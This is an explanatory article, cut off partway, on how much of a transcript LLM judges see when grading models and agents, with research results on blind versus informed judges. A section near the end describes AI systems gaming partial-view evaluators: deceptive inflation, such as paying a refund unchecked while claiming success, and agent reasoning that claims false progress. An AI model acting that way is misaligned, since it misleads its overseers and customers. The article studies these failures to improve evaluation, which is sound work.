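# Giving LLM judges less context than the model under test

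## What an LLM judge is shown

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's work. Developers and researchers use one when a simple program cannot check the answer, such as when judging whether a summary is faithful or a support agent handled a complaint properly. Before LLM judges, they either had people read the outputs, which is slow and expensive, or had a program score the outputs' overlap with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended writing. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models provided an alternative, because they can follow written grading instructions and apply them to any number of outputs. Developers and researchers now use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models, filter training data and supply the reward signal for training new models.

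You et al. define the judge as a function that takes the item under evaluation and some supplied context, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. This kind of judge has only the supplied text as evidence and cannot open a database to see whether a refund went through. (Agentic judges, a newer design, can run tools and fetch evidence before they decide.) Whoever builds the grader therefore has to choose what goes into the judge's prompt, which is often much less than the tested model read and wrote.

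### One run, part by part

A transcript is the full record of a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists its contents as outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and any other interactions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the evaluation group METR and others, gives much the same list for logs and adds metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes.

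For example, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges on a customer-support desk with a written procedure. An agent must check who the customer is, find the order, read the policy that applies to the product, and confirm that the order qualifies before paying a refund. The payment must match the authorised sum, and the agent closes the case by replying to the customer. Mohammadi's agent is a fixed script, but a language model could do the same job. The company would put the procedure in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. If a customer wrote that a $40 kettle had arrived broken and asked for the money back, the model would write a line of reasoning saying that it needs the order first, then call the lookup tool, which would return the order record. It would repeat this cycle of reasoning, call and result for the policy, the eligibility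 check and the refund, then tell the customer that $40 is on its way.

Each reader of this run sees a different part of it. The right-hand column below is for a reply-only judge, which reads the request and the final reply but not the steps between them.

| Part of the run | Customer | Model under test | Reply-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | no | reads it | no |
| Customer's request | wrote it | reads it | reads it |
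| Reasoning | usually not | writes it | no |
| Tool calls | no | writes them | no |
| Tool results | no | reads them | no |
| Final reply | reads it | writes it | reads it |
| Payment system afterwards | on a bank statement | only through tool results | no |

The last row lies outside the transcript altogether. Anthropic calls it the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment, and gives the case of an agent that reports a booked flight: the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge can therefore read every word of a transcript and still not know how the run ended. (The vocabulary is a small trap here. Mohammadi uses the name "outcome judge" for the judge that reads only the request and the reply, and that judge never sees the outcome in Anthropic's sense.)

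### Transcripts, views and verdicts

A little notation makes the choice precise. Write the full transcript as

T = (p, u, (r₁, c₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, cₙ, oₙ), a)

where p is the system prompt, u the user's request, a the final reply, and each step i consists of some reasoning rᵢ, a tool call cᵢ and the tool's result oᵢ. In a longer conversation, u and a become a series of turns. A view V is a rule that turns T into the text the judge reads. It can delete parts of T or shorten them, and it can add material that was never in T, such as a rubric question or a reference answer. The verdict is then J(V(T)). A judge on the full view reads all of T. For the reply-only judge, V(T) = (u, a).

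If two runs T and T′ differ but V(T) = V(T′), the judge gets the same input for both, so any difference between its verdicts is chance. Suppose that in a second kettle run the model skips the eligibility check but still refunds the correct $40. The customer gets the same reply, word for word, so a reply-only judge cannot tell the two runs apart. Mohammadi made pairs like this by editing one step of a correct run, then gave both versions to a reply-only judge with random sampling switched off. In all 151 pairs, the judge returned the same verdict, stated confidence and rationale for both versions. A stronger model would do no better with the same view, which is easy to forget when the judge gives a fluent explanation for each verdict.

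### Cutting is the default

Anyone who uses a standard evaluation toolkit is probably already giving the judge less context than the model under test. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, includes built-in model graders, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents what they are shown. The `include_history` setting is off by default, so the grader's prompt contains only the original task input, the final answer, a grading criterion and some instructions. This makes the standard grader a reply-only judge with a criterion added. Turning the setting on adds the full chat history, and developers can also pass a function that formats the history differently. The default grader model is also worth checking, because if nobody names one, Inspect uses the model under evaluation to grade its own answers.

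Inspect Scout, a companion library from Meridian Labs for analysing transcripts, starts from the other end. Its LLM scanner numbers the messages in a transcript, pastes them into a prompt and adds a question, for instance whether the assistant refused the user's request. The judge has to explain its answer, cite message numbers, and finish with the answer on a line of its own. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* lists four options for filtering what goes in:

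| Option | What it removes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `exclude_system` | system messages | on |
| `exclude_reasoning` | reasoning | off |
| `exclude_tool_usage` | tool calls and their results | off |
| `transform` | whatever the developer's own function filters out | none |

A developer can also restrict a scanner to certain message roles, such as the assistant's messages alone, as UK AISI's *Scanners* explains. If a transcript is too long for the judge's context window (the most text a model can take in at once), Scout splits it into segments and has the judge answer the question for each one separately, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*.

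In the bad kettle run, Scout's defaults let the judge see the tool calls, which show that the model issued a refund without first checking eligibility. But the defaults remove the system prompt, which contains the rule requiring that check. The judge must then guess at the company's policy unless the developer knows to restate the rule in the question or switch the filter off.

The two defaults can also cause confusion between teams, because Scout scanners can serve as scorers in Inspect. Two teams with the same toolkit and the same logs may therefore grade a run on views that share only the request and the reply. Keeping the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the judge reads the model's actual reasoning either, since a log may hold only a summary. Dubois and colleagues note that the availability of reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. According to Scout's release notes (Meridian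 Labs, 2026), the scanner has rendered full, summarized and redacted thinking differently since April 2026.

Research judges vary at least as much. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six methods for grading agents that operate a phone. One has a mode in which the judge gets only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on it. Another gives the judge the whole run as formatted text, and a third combines the last screenshot with a summary of the steps. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking judges of agent behaviour, instead aims to give the judge the same information as the agent. For each step, the judge gets what the agent had at that moment, including its list of tools, and what the agent then did. This also limits the judge's context, since it leaves out all later steps.

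### How MT-Bench laid out a conversation

How to lay out a conversation for an LLM judge has been a question since the method began. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots on 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The second turn usually depended on the first. For example, a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii was followed by "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." To compare two assistants on such an item, the judge has to consider two questions and four answers.

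Zheng and colleagues tried two designs. The first split the two turns into separate prompts, and the judge struggled to locate the assistant's earlier response. In one case the paper reproduces, GPT-4 judged wrongly because it referred to the wrong text. The second design put both complete conversations in one prompt, assistant A's followed by assistant B's, with an instruction to focus on the second question. The team reports that this significantly reduced the problem, and they adopted it.

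In this early case, the fix was to show the judge the whole conversation. The Hawaii item shows why this was needed, since nobody can tell whether a text is a rewrite without seeing the original. MultiChallenge, a later benchmark of multi-turn conversations, gave its judge a written question instead of the conversation.

### Why builders cut anyway

The simplest reason to show a judge less is cost. When Zheng and colleagues added a few worked examples to their judge's prompt, each call became four times as expensive. Some transcripts are also too large for many models. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a desktop computer, sends the judge an entire run in one request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and some 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle these requests, while Claude, Gemini and open models gave errors about payload size, the number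 of images or the context window. Extra text can also distract the judge. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, and the padding fooled two of their 2023 judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Other text biases the judge towards a verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) studies one such case, in which an agent's written reasoning claims progress that the agent never made. A judge can also have trouble with the same material as the model under test. In one MT-Bench case, GPT-4 correctly calculated a bookshop bill of $280 when asked alone, but after reading a candidate answer of $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. If a test is hard because the conversation is long or tangled, a judge that reads the whole conversation faces the same difficulty.

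Cheaper models with larger context windows would remove cost and size as reasons to give a judge less context. The other reasons would remain, and they involve the stronger claim that a judge may grade better when it has read less. Whether it does depends on which of two meanings of "better" is used.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, whether on a second pass, with a different judge model, or with a reworded prompt. It is never perfect in practice. UK AISI warns that graders often sample with some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. It adds that setting the randomness to zero reduces the problem but does not always remove it. Validity is how far verdicts track the property the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, a judge that always answers "pass" is perfectly reliable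 but has no validity.

Real judges can drift some way towards that extreme. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims altered only the style and should have left the verdict alone. Others changed the claim's scope or certainty, for example from saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin to saying that it improves performance in all of them. Human annotators alone decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where all the judges were steady, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so they would have scored well on a test of steadiness alone.

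*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how this can produce a false finding. Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent was given the wrong destination. A judge compared each agent's output with six known facts and flagged any statement that contradicted them. When every agent could read its teammates' outputs, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. But the judge also counted it as a hallucination when a planner caught the error and wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona.

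Rodrigues then had three judges from three vendors label the saved outputs again, separating values that an output asserted from values it attributed to somebody else. The new labels reproduced most of the increase, at 0.20, when both kinds of value were counted. When only asserted values were counted, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Humans haven't yet validated the new labels, so the exact figures may change. The problem with the original flags was the question the judges were asked, since several judges agreed on the flags and the outputs contained all the evidence needed to see what was wrong with them. A good view is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

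### Counting a judge's errors

Evaluators usually measure a judge's validity by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts, or with faults they already know are in the runs. In an invented example, human graders consider 20 of 100 runs to be failures.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound run | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

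*Agreement* is the share of runs on which the judge and humans give the same verdict, which here is (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. That is only 8 points higher than the 80% a judge would score by passing every run.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It asks how much agreement one would expect if the two graders kept their overall habits but gave their verdicts independently of each other. The humans fail 20% of runs and the judge flags 16%, so they would both say "failed" on 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of runs and both say "sound" on 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2%. Expected agreement is therefore 70.4%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge actually covers:

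κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

The MT-Bench results show why correcting for chance matters. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human experts agreed 66% of the time if ties counted and 85% if they did not. Random choice would give 33% agreement with ties, since there are three possible verdicts, and 50% without them. The 66% is therefore about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the 85% is 70% of the way. Kappa makes this correction, but it measures only agreement with another grader, whether or not that grader is reliable. When Rodrigues scored the three new judges the old way, counting every mention of a wrong value, their kappa with the original judge was a respectable 0.708, even though that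 way of scoring had led to the wrong conclusion.

*Failure recall* is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The other 8 are missed failures. *False alarms* are sound runs that the judge flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone. One of the judges in Mohammadi's tests, a small model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean ones.

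Papers define "false positive" and "recall" in opposite ways. Mohammadi counts a detected fault as the positive result, so a "false positive" is a flag on a clean run and "recall" is the share of faults caught. *Gaming the Judge* counts success as the positive result, so a "false positive" is a failed run that the judge passes and "recall" is the share of successful runs that it passes. Under the first convention, the judge in the table above has a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 60%. Under the second, the same 100 verdicts give a false positive rate of 40% and a recall of 95%. Readers need to check which verdict each paper counts as positive before comparing their rates.

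## Choosing the evidence the judge needs

For each criterion, the designer of a grader can imagine two runs that are as alike as possible but deserve different verdicts, then include the parts that differ in what the judge sees. In the kettle example, the runs with and without the eligibility check differ only in one tool call and its result, so a judge of procedure needs the tool calls. It also needs the written procedure, because otherwise it has no basis for treating the missing call as a fault. A judge of whether the reply was polite doesn't need the tool calls or the procedure.

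Here is the same exercise for six common criteria, assuming a judge with no tools of its own.

| Criterion | Evidence that can change the verdict | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | the question, the answer and, where only one answer is right, a trusted solution | the judge relies on its own memory of the subject |
| Faithfulness to a source | the output and the passages the model worked from | contradictions pass, or supported claims look invented |
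| Obeying a system prompt | the rules that apply, and every output or action they govern | the judge guesses at the rules |
| Following a procedure | the procedure, the tool calls in order, and any results that decide the next step | a skipped check leaves no mark on the reply |
| Honesty about what was done | the claims in the reply, plus the tool calls and results they describe | "I ran the tests" reads the same whether or not a test ran |
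| Harmful content | the request, the reply, the safety policy in force, and the meaning of unfamiliar terms | the judge applies its own idea of harm, or misses slang |

To grade correct answers and harmful content, the judge mostly needs the request and the reply. The criteria in the middle four rows usually require material that a reply-only judge never gets. A single judge that grades all six criteria needs everything in the second column, which brings back the cost and distraction that led builders to cut context. Separate judges can each be given a short context, and a question written for the test item can sometimes include the missing rule or fact in one sentence.

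### Why a stronger judge does not help

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had to find the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. Human annotators marked this as an error because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the reply found no error in three separate attempts. When the same judge also read the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

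Had the passages really been silent on cost, the same reply would have been correct, and a judge that reads only the reply gets identical text in both situations. The previous section noted that any difference between its verdicts is then chance. The full argument takes four steps:

1. Take a failed run T and a sound run T′ with the same view, so that V(T) = V(T′) = v.
2. The judge reads v both times. Its verdicts may vary from one reading to the next, so let q be the probability that it flags v.
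3. It then flags the failed run with probability q and the sound run with probability q. Its paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their sound twins, is q − q = 0.
4. It errs on the failed run with probability 1 − q and on the sound run with probability q. The expected number of errors on the pair is (1 − q) + q = 1, whatever q is.

None of these steps depends on the judge's size, training or prompt. A harsher prompt only raises q, so the judge misses fewer failures but gives more false alarms. The general result, that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, is called the data-processing inequality.

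High accuracy can hide the problem. If 5% of the runs that look the same to the judge are failures, even the most accurate judge possible can do no better on those runs than pass them all, which makes it 95% accurate on them while missing every failure.

A designer can also use the argument to decide what to leave out. Kumar and colleagues call a summary of a situation adequate if any two situations that it merges deserve the same verdict. They adapt this idea from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Here, a view is adequate for a criterion if any two runs that give the judge the same view deserve the same verdict on that criterion. In principle, a designer can safely cut anything whose removal leaves the view adequate. A view can be adequate for one criterion and useless for another, so the table has to treat each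 criterion separately.

A model can get the final answer right without following the required procedure. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models arithmetic tasks that required tool calls in a set order, and checked the calls with a program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the final answer right in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of the calls. Some of the violations may be harmless, such as making several calls at once when the task listed them one after another. A judge that reads only the answer can't tell harmless violations from skipped steps.

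### Tools and outside knowledge

All this applies to a judge that has only its view to go on. A judge with tools can also gather evidence itself. If it can query the payment system, it can distinguish a run that refunded $40 from one that only promised to. The same query would not reveal the skipped eligibility check, because both kettle runs result in the same payment. To detect the skipped check, the judge would need the company's systems to log eligibility checks too.

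Outside knowledge doesn't help the judge separate two runs with the same view, because it brings the same knowledge to both. It can help when the verdict depends on a fact about the world rather than on what happened in the run. For example, if two models answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, both are right however they got there, and a judge that knows the capital doesn't need a transcript.

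Elkoussy and Perez's work also shows how unreliable this kind of knowledge can be. They asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 open-source Python repositories, which gave 1,917 usable runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged whether each answer was correct, seeing only the question and the answer. Between 77% and 90% of the answers it accepted from the two larger models were correct, compared with between 9.5% and 11.5% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B.

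The drop is partly due to Qwen3.5-9B's low accuracy. The model was right only about 11% of the time under the default prompt and 8% under a stricter one, so a judge that accepted answers at random would have had about the same precision. But the judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The published rates imply that, under the default prompt, it accepted about 35% of the correct answers from both Qwen3.5-9B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, but about 32% of the smaller model's wrong answers compared with about 5% of the larger model's. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to errors that are "confidently wrong in ways the blind judge cannot detect". Validating the judge only on the larger models would not have revealed the problem.

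To judge correctness, the useful missing evidence was the true file path, which Elkoussy and Perez had and used for their own scoring. Their experiment doesn't show that the judge needed the trace for this. They did run a judge that read the trace, but they asked it whether the trace supported every claim in the answer, a question for which the trace was the useful evidence. Correctness and support can give opposite verdicts on the same run. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was correct about half the time, yet a program that searched the files the model had opened found full support for none of those correct answers.

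### What the source is worth

For faithfulness, the main experiment is that of Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho. They compared a "blind" judge, which read the output and sometimes the question, with an "informed" judge, which also read the material that the output had to respect. The model, the instructions and the scoring stayed the same. They used seven public datasets:

| Dataset | What the tested system wrote | What the blind judge lacked |
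|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | answers and summaries based on supplied text | the supplied text |
| FRANK | news summaries | the article |
| LLM-AggreFact | claims about a document | the document |
| HaluEval | answers, dialogue replies and summaries | the supporting knowledge |
| WMT-MQM | translations | the original sentence |
| IFEval | responses to instructions with checkable constraints | the instruction |
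| GSM8K | solutions to arithmetic word problems | the problem |

The cleanest comparison comes from LLM-AggreFact, because its human labels score the verdicts directly. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so that 0.5 is chance. Over 1,100 claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive of them, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the extra money bought almost nothing when the document was missing. RAGTruth gave the same picture under its own scoring rules. Opus without the source had an F1 of 0.217, while Gemini with the source had 0.336. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.)

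Whether the source helps a judge find more errors is less clear. On 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 errors marked by people, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. These figures depend on how one matches the judge's complaints to the marked errors. Kumar and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified the error. When they instead counted any complaint that quoted the faulty text, the blind judge found 95% and the informed judge 92%. The blind judge does well under the second rule because it objects to so much of the text. In the comparison of the three judges, the blind versions flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers with no errors.

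So the more dependable benefit is fewer false alarms. On FRANK, the blind judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, its false alarms fell to 31%, and its recall fell slightly too. A judge that lacks the source has to guess, and these judges mostly guessed that something was wrong. With the second-floor answer, by contrast, the judge saw nothing wrong. A designer who expects missing evidence to cause only missed failures will overlook the false alarms.

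The source helped only slightly on some tasks and hurt on others. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents. For translations out of English, the source lowered recall by 7 to 11 points. Before scoring any verdicts, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. With the source, recall fell by 0.10 on average for errors visible in the output itself and rose by 0.21 for errors whose evidence lay entirely outside it. This is the best direct support for choosing evidence separately for each criterion, but it is somewhat fragile. Leaving out the two language pairs where the source did harm reduces the correlation from 0.65 to 0.58, below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance.

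They wrote down 83 testable clauses before the relevant runs and tested 81. Only 32 met their bar, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Three came out significantly the other way: they had expected the source to help with translations, a blind judge to do worse without the question, and judges to improve if they first restated the source. Every prediction that used information theory to calculate the value of evidence for each item failed or came out null. The predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts, such as informed judges beating blind ones. The predictions were kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp, and no person checked the matching of complaints to errors. The theory is therefore a good guide to which evidence to look for, but it doesn't reliably predict how much any piece of evidence will improve a judge.

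### A reference answer is not a source

Many teams already have a reference answer for each test item, and it is much shorter than a source document. Whether it can stand in for the source depends on how many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge different combinations on two datasets and measured its balanced accuracy:

| What the judge had besides the output | News summaries (FRANK) | Questions with one answer (HaluEval) |
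|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A news article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge given one reference summary is likely to call a faithful sentence unsupported if the reference left out what it covers. Adding the reference to the article raised the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%, perhaps because the judge compared the two summaries and neglected the article. For questions with one right answer, the reference was better evidence than the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. Kumar and colleagues repeated both experiments twice with similar results, but each experiment covers only one dataset and one judge model.

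The judge was also tested with a wrong source, taken from another item of the same kind. On RAGTruth, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong source, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true one. A retrieval bug that attaches the wrong document to each item could therefore cause more false alarms than giving the judge no document.

Even the user's question can mislead the judge. On HaluEval, the blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it read the answer alone and 54% when it also read the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

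### How much of the source, and which judge

A judge can check claims adequately with much less than the full source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Removing only those sentences nearly tripled false alarms. In a separate test, placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 5 points. Most of the source itself was unnecessary but harmless, so cutting it mainly saves money.

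Two changes to the prompt also helped. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, but lowered recall by half a point. Listing the specific requirements that the answer had to meet removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, more than any other change tested. The whole gain in recall came from providing the source. The estimates of these separate effects come from an analysis chosen after the planned one failed, so they deserve some caution. They do fit the table of criteria, in which most rows require both a standard and evidence to check against it.

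Once the judge has the right evidence, it may not need to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from DeBERTa, a small model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. The checker found only 64% of the marked errors in RAGTruth when they used it directly on pairs of sentences. They then arranged its outputs in a graph that linked each claim in the answer to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it. With the graph, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the informed language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. These recall figures depend on the more lenient way of matching complaints to errors.

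The checker suits answers that stay close to a document's wording, but it is nearly useless for summaries that paraphrase freely. On HaluEval's summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the correct ones.

### Evidence that judges have but do not use

A judge that has the context it needs can still reach the wrong verdict. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the context that the responses drew on. The judge checks, in order, whether a refusal to answer was justified, which response is more faithful to the context, which is more complete, and which is more concise. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models tested, got 55.3% of the pairs right, where a pair counts only if the judge chooses correctly with the responses in both orders. Every judge had the context, so the results don't measure how much context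 helps. The models are old by now, and the task is harder than LLM-AggreFact's, where the judge checks one claim at a time.

The strongest evidence that extra context may change little comes from tests of safety judges. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, mostly on whether a user's request was unsafe, and added short explanations of slang, local references or recent events in the request. On 194 English prompts built around concepts from after July 2024, the explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, they brought no consistent gain, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. Explanations taken from other prompts caused no notable drop in either set.

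That last result seems to clash with the harm done by a wrong source on RAGTruth. The likely difference is what the judge had to do with the text. A judge can easily ignore an explanation of a word that does not occur in the request, but it must check every claim against the source document, so it can't ignore a wrong one without ignoring the task. Irrelevant background is therefore a much smaller risk than a wrong source document.

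Alloula and colleagues then varied the safety policy in the prompt, and the judges did poorly. Removing the policy hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying their own idea of safety. When the researchers substituted altered policies, such as one that made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, though following the new policies would have meant changing more than 15%. The judges adapted more than twice as well when the researchers removed all mention of safety from the prompt and had them sort requests into classes 1 and 2 under the same rules.

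For the harmful-content row of the table, pasting a company's policy into the prompt may therefore have no effect where the policy differs from what the judge learned in training. A designer can test this by reversing one rule and checking whether the relevant verdicts reverse too. If they don't, neutral labels are easy to try.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 judges on pairs of multi-turn conversations, one of which had a flaw planted in a single turn. The paper reports that the ranking was stable under "partial observability", meaning that recalculating it from random samples of the verdicts, even a 10% sample, gave nearly the same order. This shows that comparing judges can take far fewer test items. It has no bearing on what each judge should read, because the conversations were not shortened for this test. The weaker judges' errors are more relevant here. When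 asked to name the type of flaw, these judges defaulted to "evasion", and the lowest-ranked judge chose it 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred.

### When the verdicts change the system

In the cases so far, a wrong verdict only spoiled a measurement, but many systems also act on verdicts, for example by sending the judge's complaints back to the model for revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets. One judge wrote a report on a model's output, the same model revised the output, and automatic scoring compared the revision with the known constraints or answers. As controls, they told some models only to revise and gave others an accurate report of what had failed.

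| After one revision | Constraints met (IFEval) | Answers correct (HaluEval) | Solutions correct (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. Models that were told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints as violated. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing for other reasons. Over three rounds of revising from the judge's reports, the pass rate on a subset of the responses fell from 85% to 68%.

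The blind judge in the IFEval test did not see the request at all, which is a harsher restriction than most real graders face. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 8 points, while a bare instruction to revise raised it by about 6. Leaving out the system prompt, as Scout does by default, could do similar damage if anyone acts on the verdicts. The results were less clear on the other two datasets. On HaluEval, the blind judge did no worse than the bare instruction to revise, and on GSM8K that instruction was by far the most harmful option. Informed reports didn't reliably help either. Those from Gemini 2.5 Flash gave little or no benefit on HaluEval and GSM8K, while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three datasets.

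Training on the verdicts goes further, because the model learns whatever earns a good one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for human evaluators who see only part of what a model does. The evaluator reads that part, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximises how good runs look on average, which may differ from how good they are. The paper proves that if the resulting model is worse than the best possible one, it must show at least one of two faults relative to that best model. In *deceptive inflation*, the model looks better because the evaluator overrates it more. In *overjustification*, the model gives up real value so that the evaluator underrates it less.

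A made-up version of the refund desk example shows both. Suppose a refund with the eligibility check is worth 10 points and one without it is worth 0. The evaluator reads only the reply. It estimates that half of the runs ending in "Your refund is on its way" skipped the check, so it rates that reply 5.

- Sometimes the eligibility tool is down. The model can admit this and pass the case to a colleague, which is worth 2 and gets a rating of 2. It can also pay without checking and send the usual reply, which is worth 0 and gets a 5. Training favours the second option, which is deceptive inflation.
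- When the tool works, the model can run the check and send the usual reply, which is worth 10 but gets a 5. It can also run the check and send the customer a long log that proves it. If the log annoys the customer enough to cost 2 points, this run is worth 8 and gets an 8. Training favours the log, which is overjustification.

An LLM judge that sets the reward after seeing only the reply is in much the same position as this evaluator. Showing it the tool calls would remove both incentives. The judge could see the unchecked payment and rate it 0, and it could give the plain reply the full 10 without requiring a log that the customer would have to read through.

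## Replacing the conversation with a written question

In a long conversation, the fact that decides whether a reply is acceptable may be several messages back. The judge can look for that fact, or a person can find it once and write it into a question, so that the judge needs only the question and the reply. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations from Scale AI. The judges agreed with human graders far more often when they were given the question instead of the conversation.

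### The nut-allergy question

In one of the conversations, a user wants help choosing a restaurant for dinner with their girlfriend. They mention that they are in downtown Chicago, they both love Italian food, and she has nut allergies. The assistant suggests restaurants. In the last message, the user asks for recipes, with all the ingredients listed, for desserts to make for her at home. This message doesn't mention nuts, so the model has to remember the allergy and realise that it applies to desserts.

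A judge that reads the conversation has to make the same connection as the model under test before it can grade the response. With a written question, the person who wrote the test item has already made that connection, and the judge is asked: "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" To answer, the judge only has to read the ingredient lists and know which ingredients contain nuts, such as marzipan, which is made with almonds.

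The person writing the question reads the whole conversation, decides what a good final reply must do or avoid, and turns that into a yes-or-no question that can be answered from the reply alone. They also have to record which answer means a pass. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues state that "yes" means the response passed, but a "yes" to their own example means that the recipes contain nuts, so applying their rule to that question would pass the dangerous recipes.

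The method works because every model under test gets the same conversation, including the assistant's earlier turns, and writes only the last reply. In the earlier notation, the judge's view is V(T) = (q, a), where q is the question and a is the final reply. Two runs on the same item differ only in a, which the judge reads in full. The judge doesn't see the conversation that contains the rule about nuts, so q includes the rule.

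An agent's run is different because the tool calls vary from run to run. A question written in advance can't include the fact that this model skipped the eligibility check. It can replace the context that is the same for every model, but not a record of what the model did.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a spoken version of the benchmark, keeps the conversation fixed because, if each model wrote its own earlier replies, one unexpected reply could make the user's later messages and the questions written for them meaningless.

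### The experiment

MultiChallenge has 273 conversations, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. They fall into four categories:

- *Instruction retention*: the user sets a rule in the first message, such as never suggesting films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and the model must still obey it at the end.
- *Inference memory*: the model must use an earlier detail that the last message doesn't mention, such as the allergy.
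- *Reliable versioned editing*: the user revises a document or plan several times and then refers back to an earlier version.
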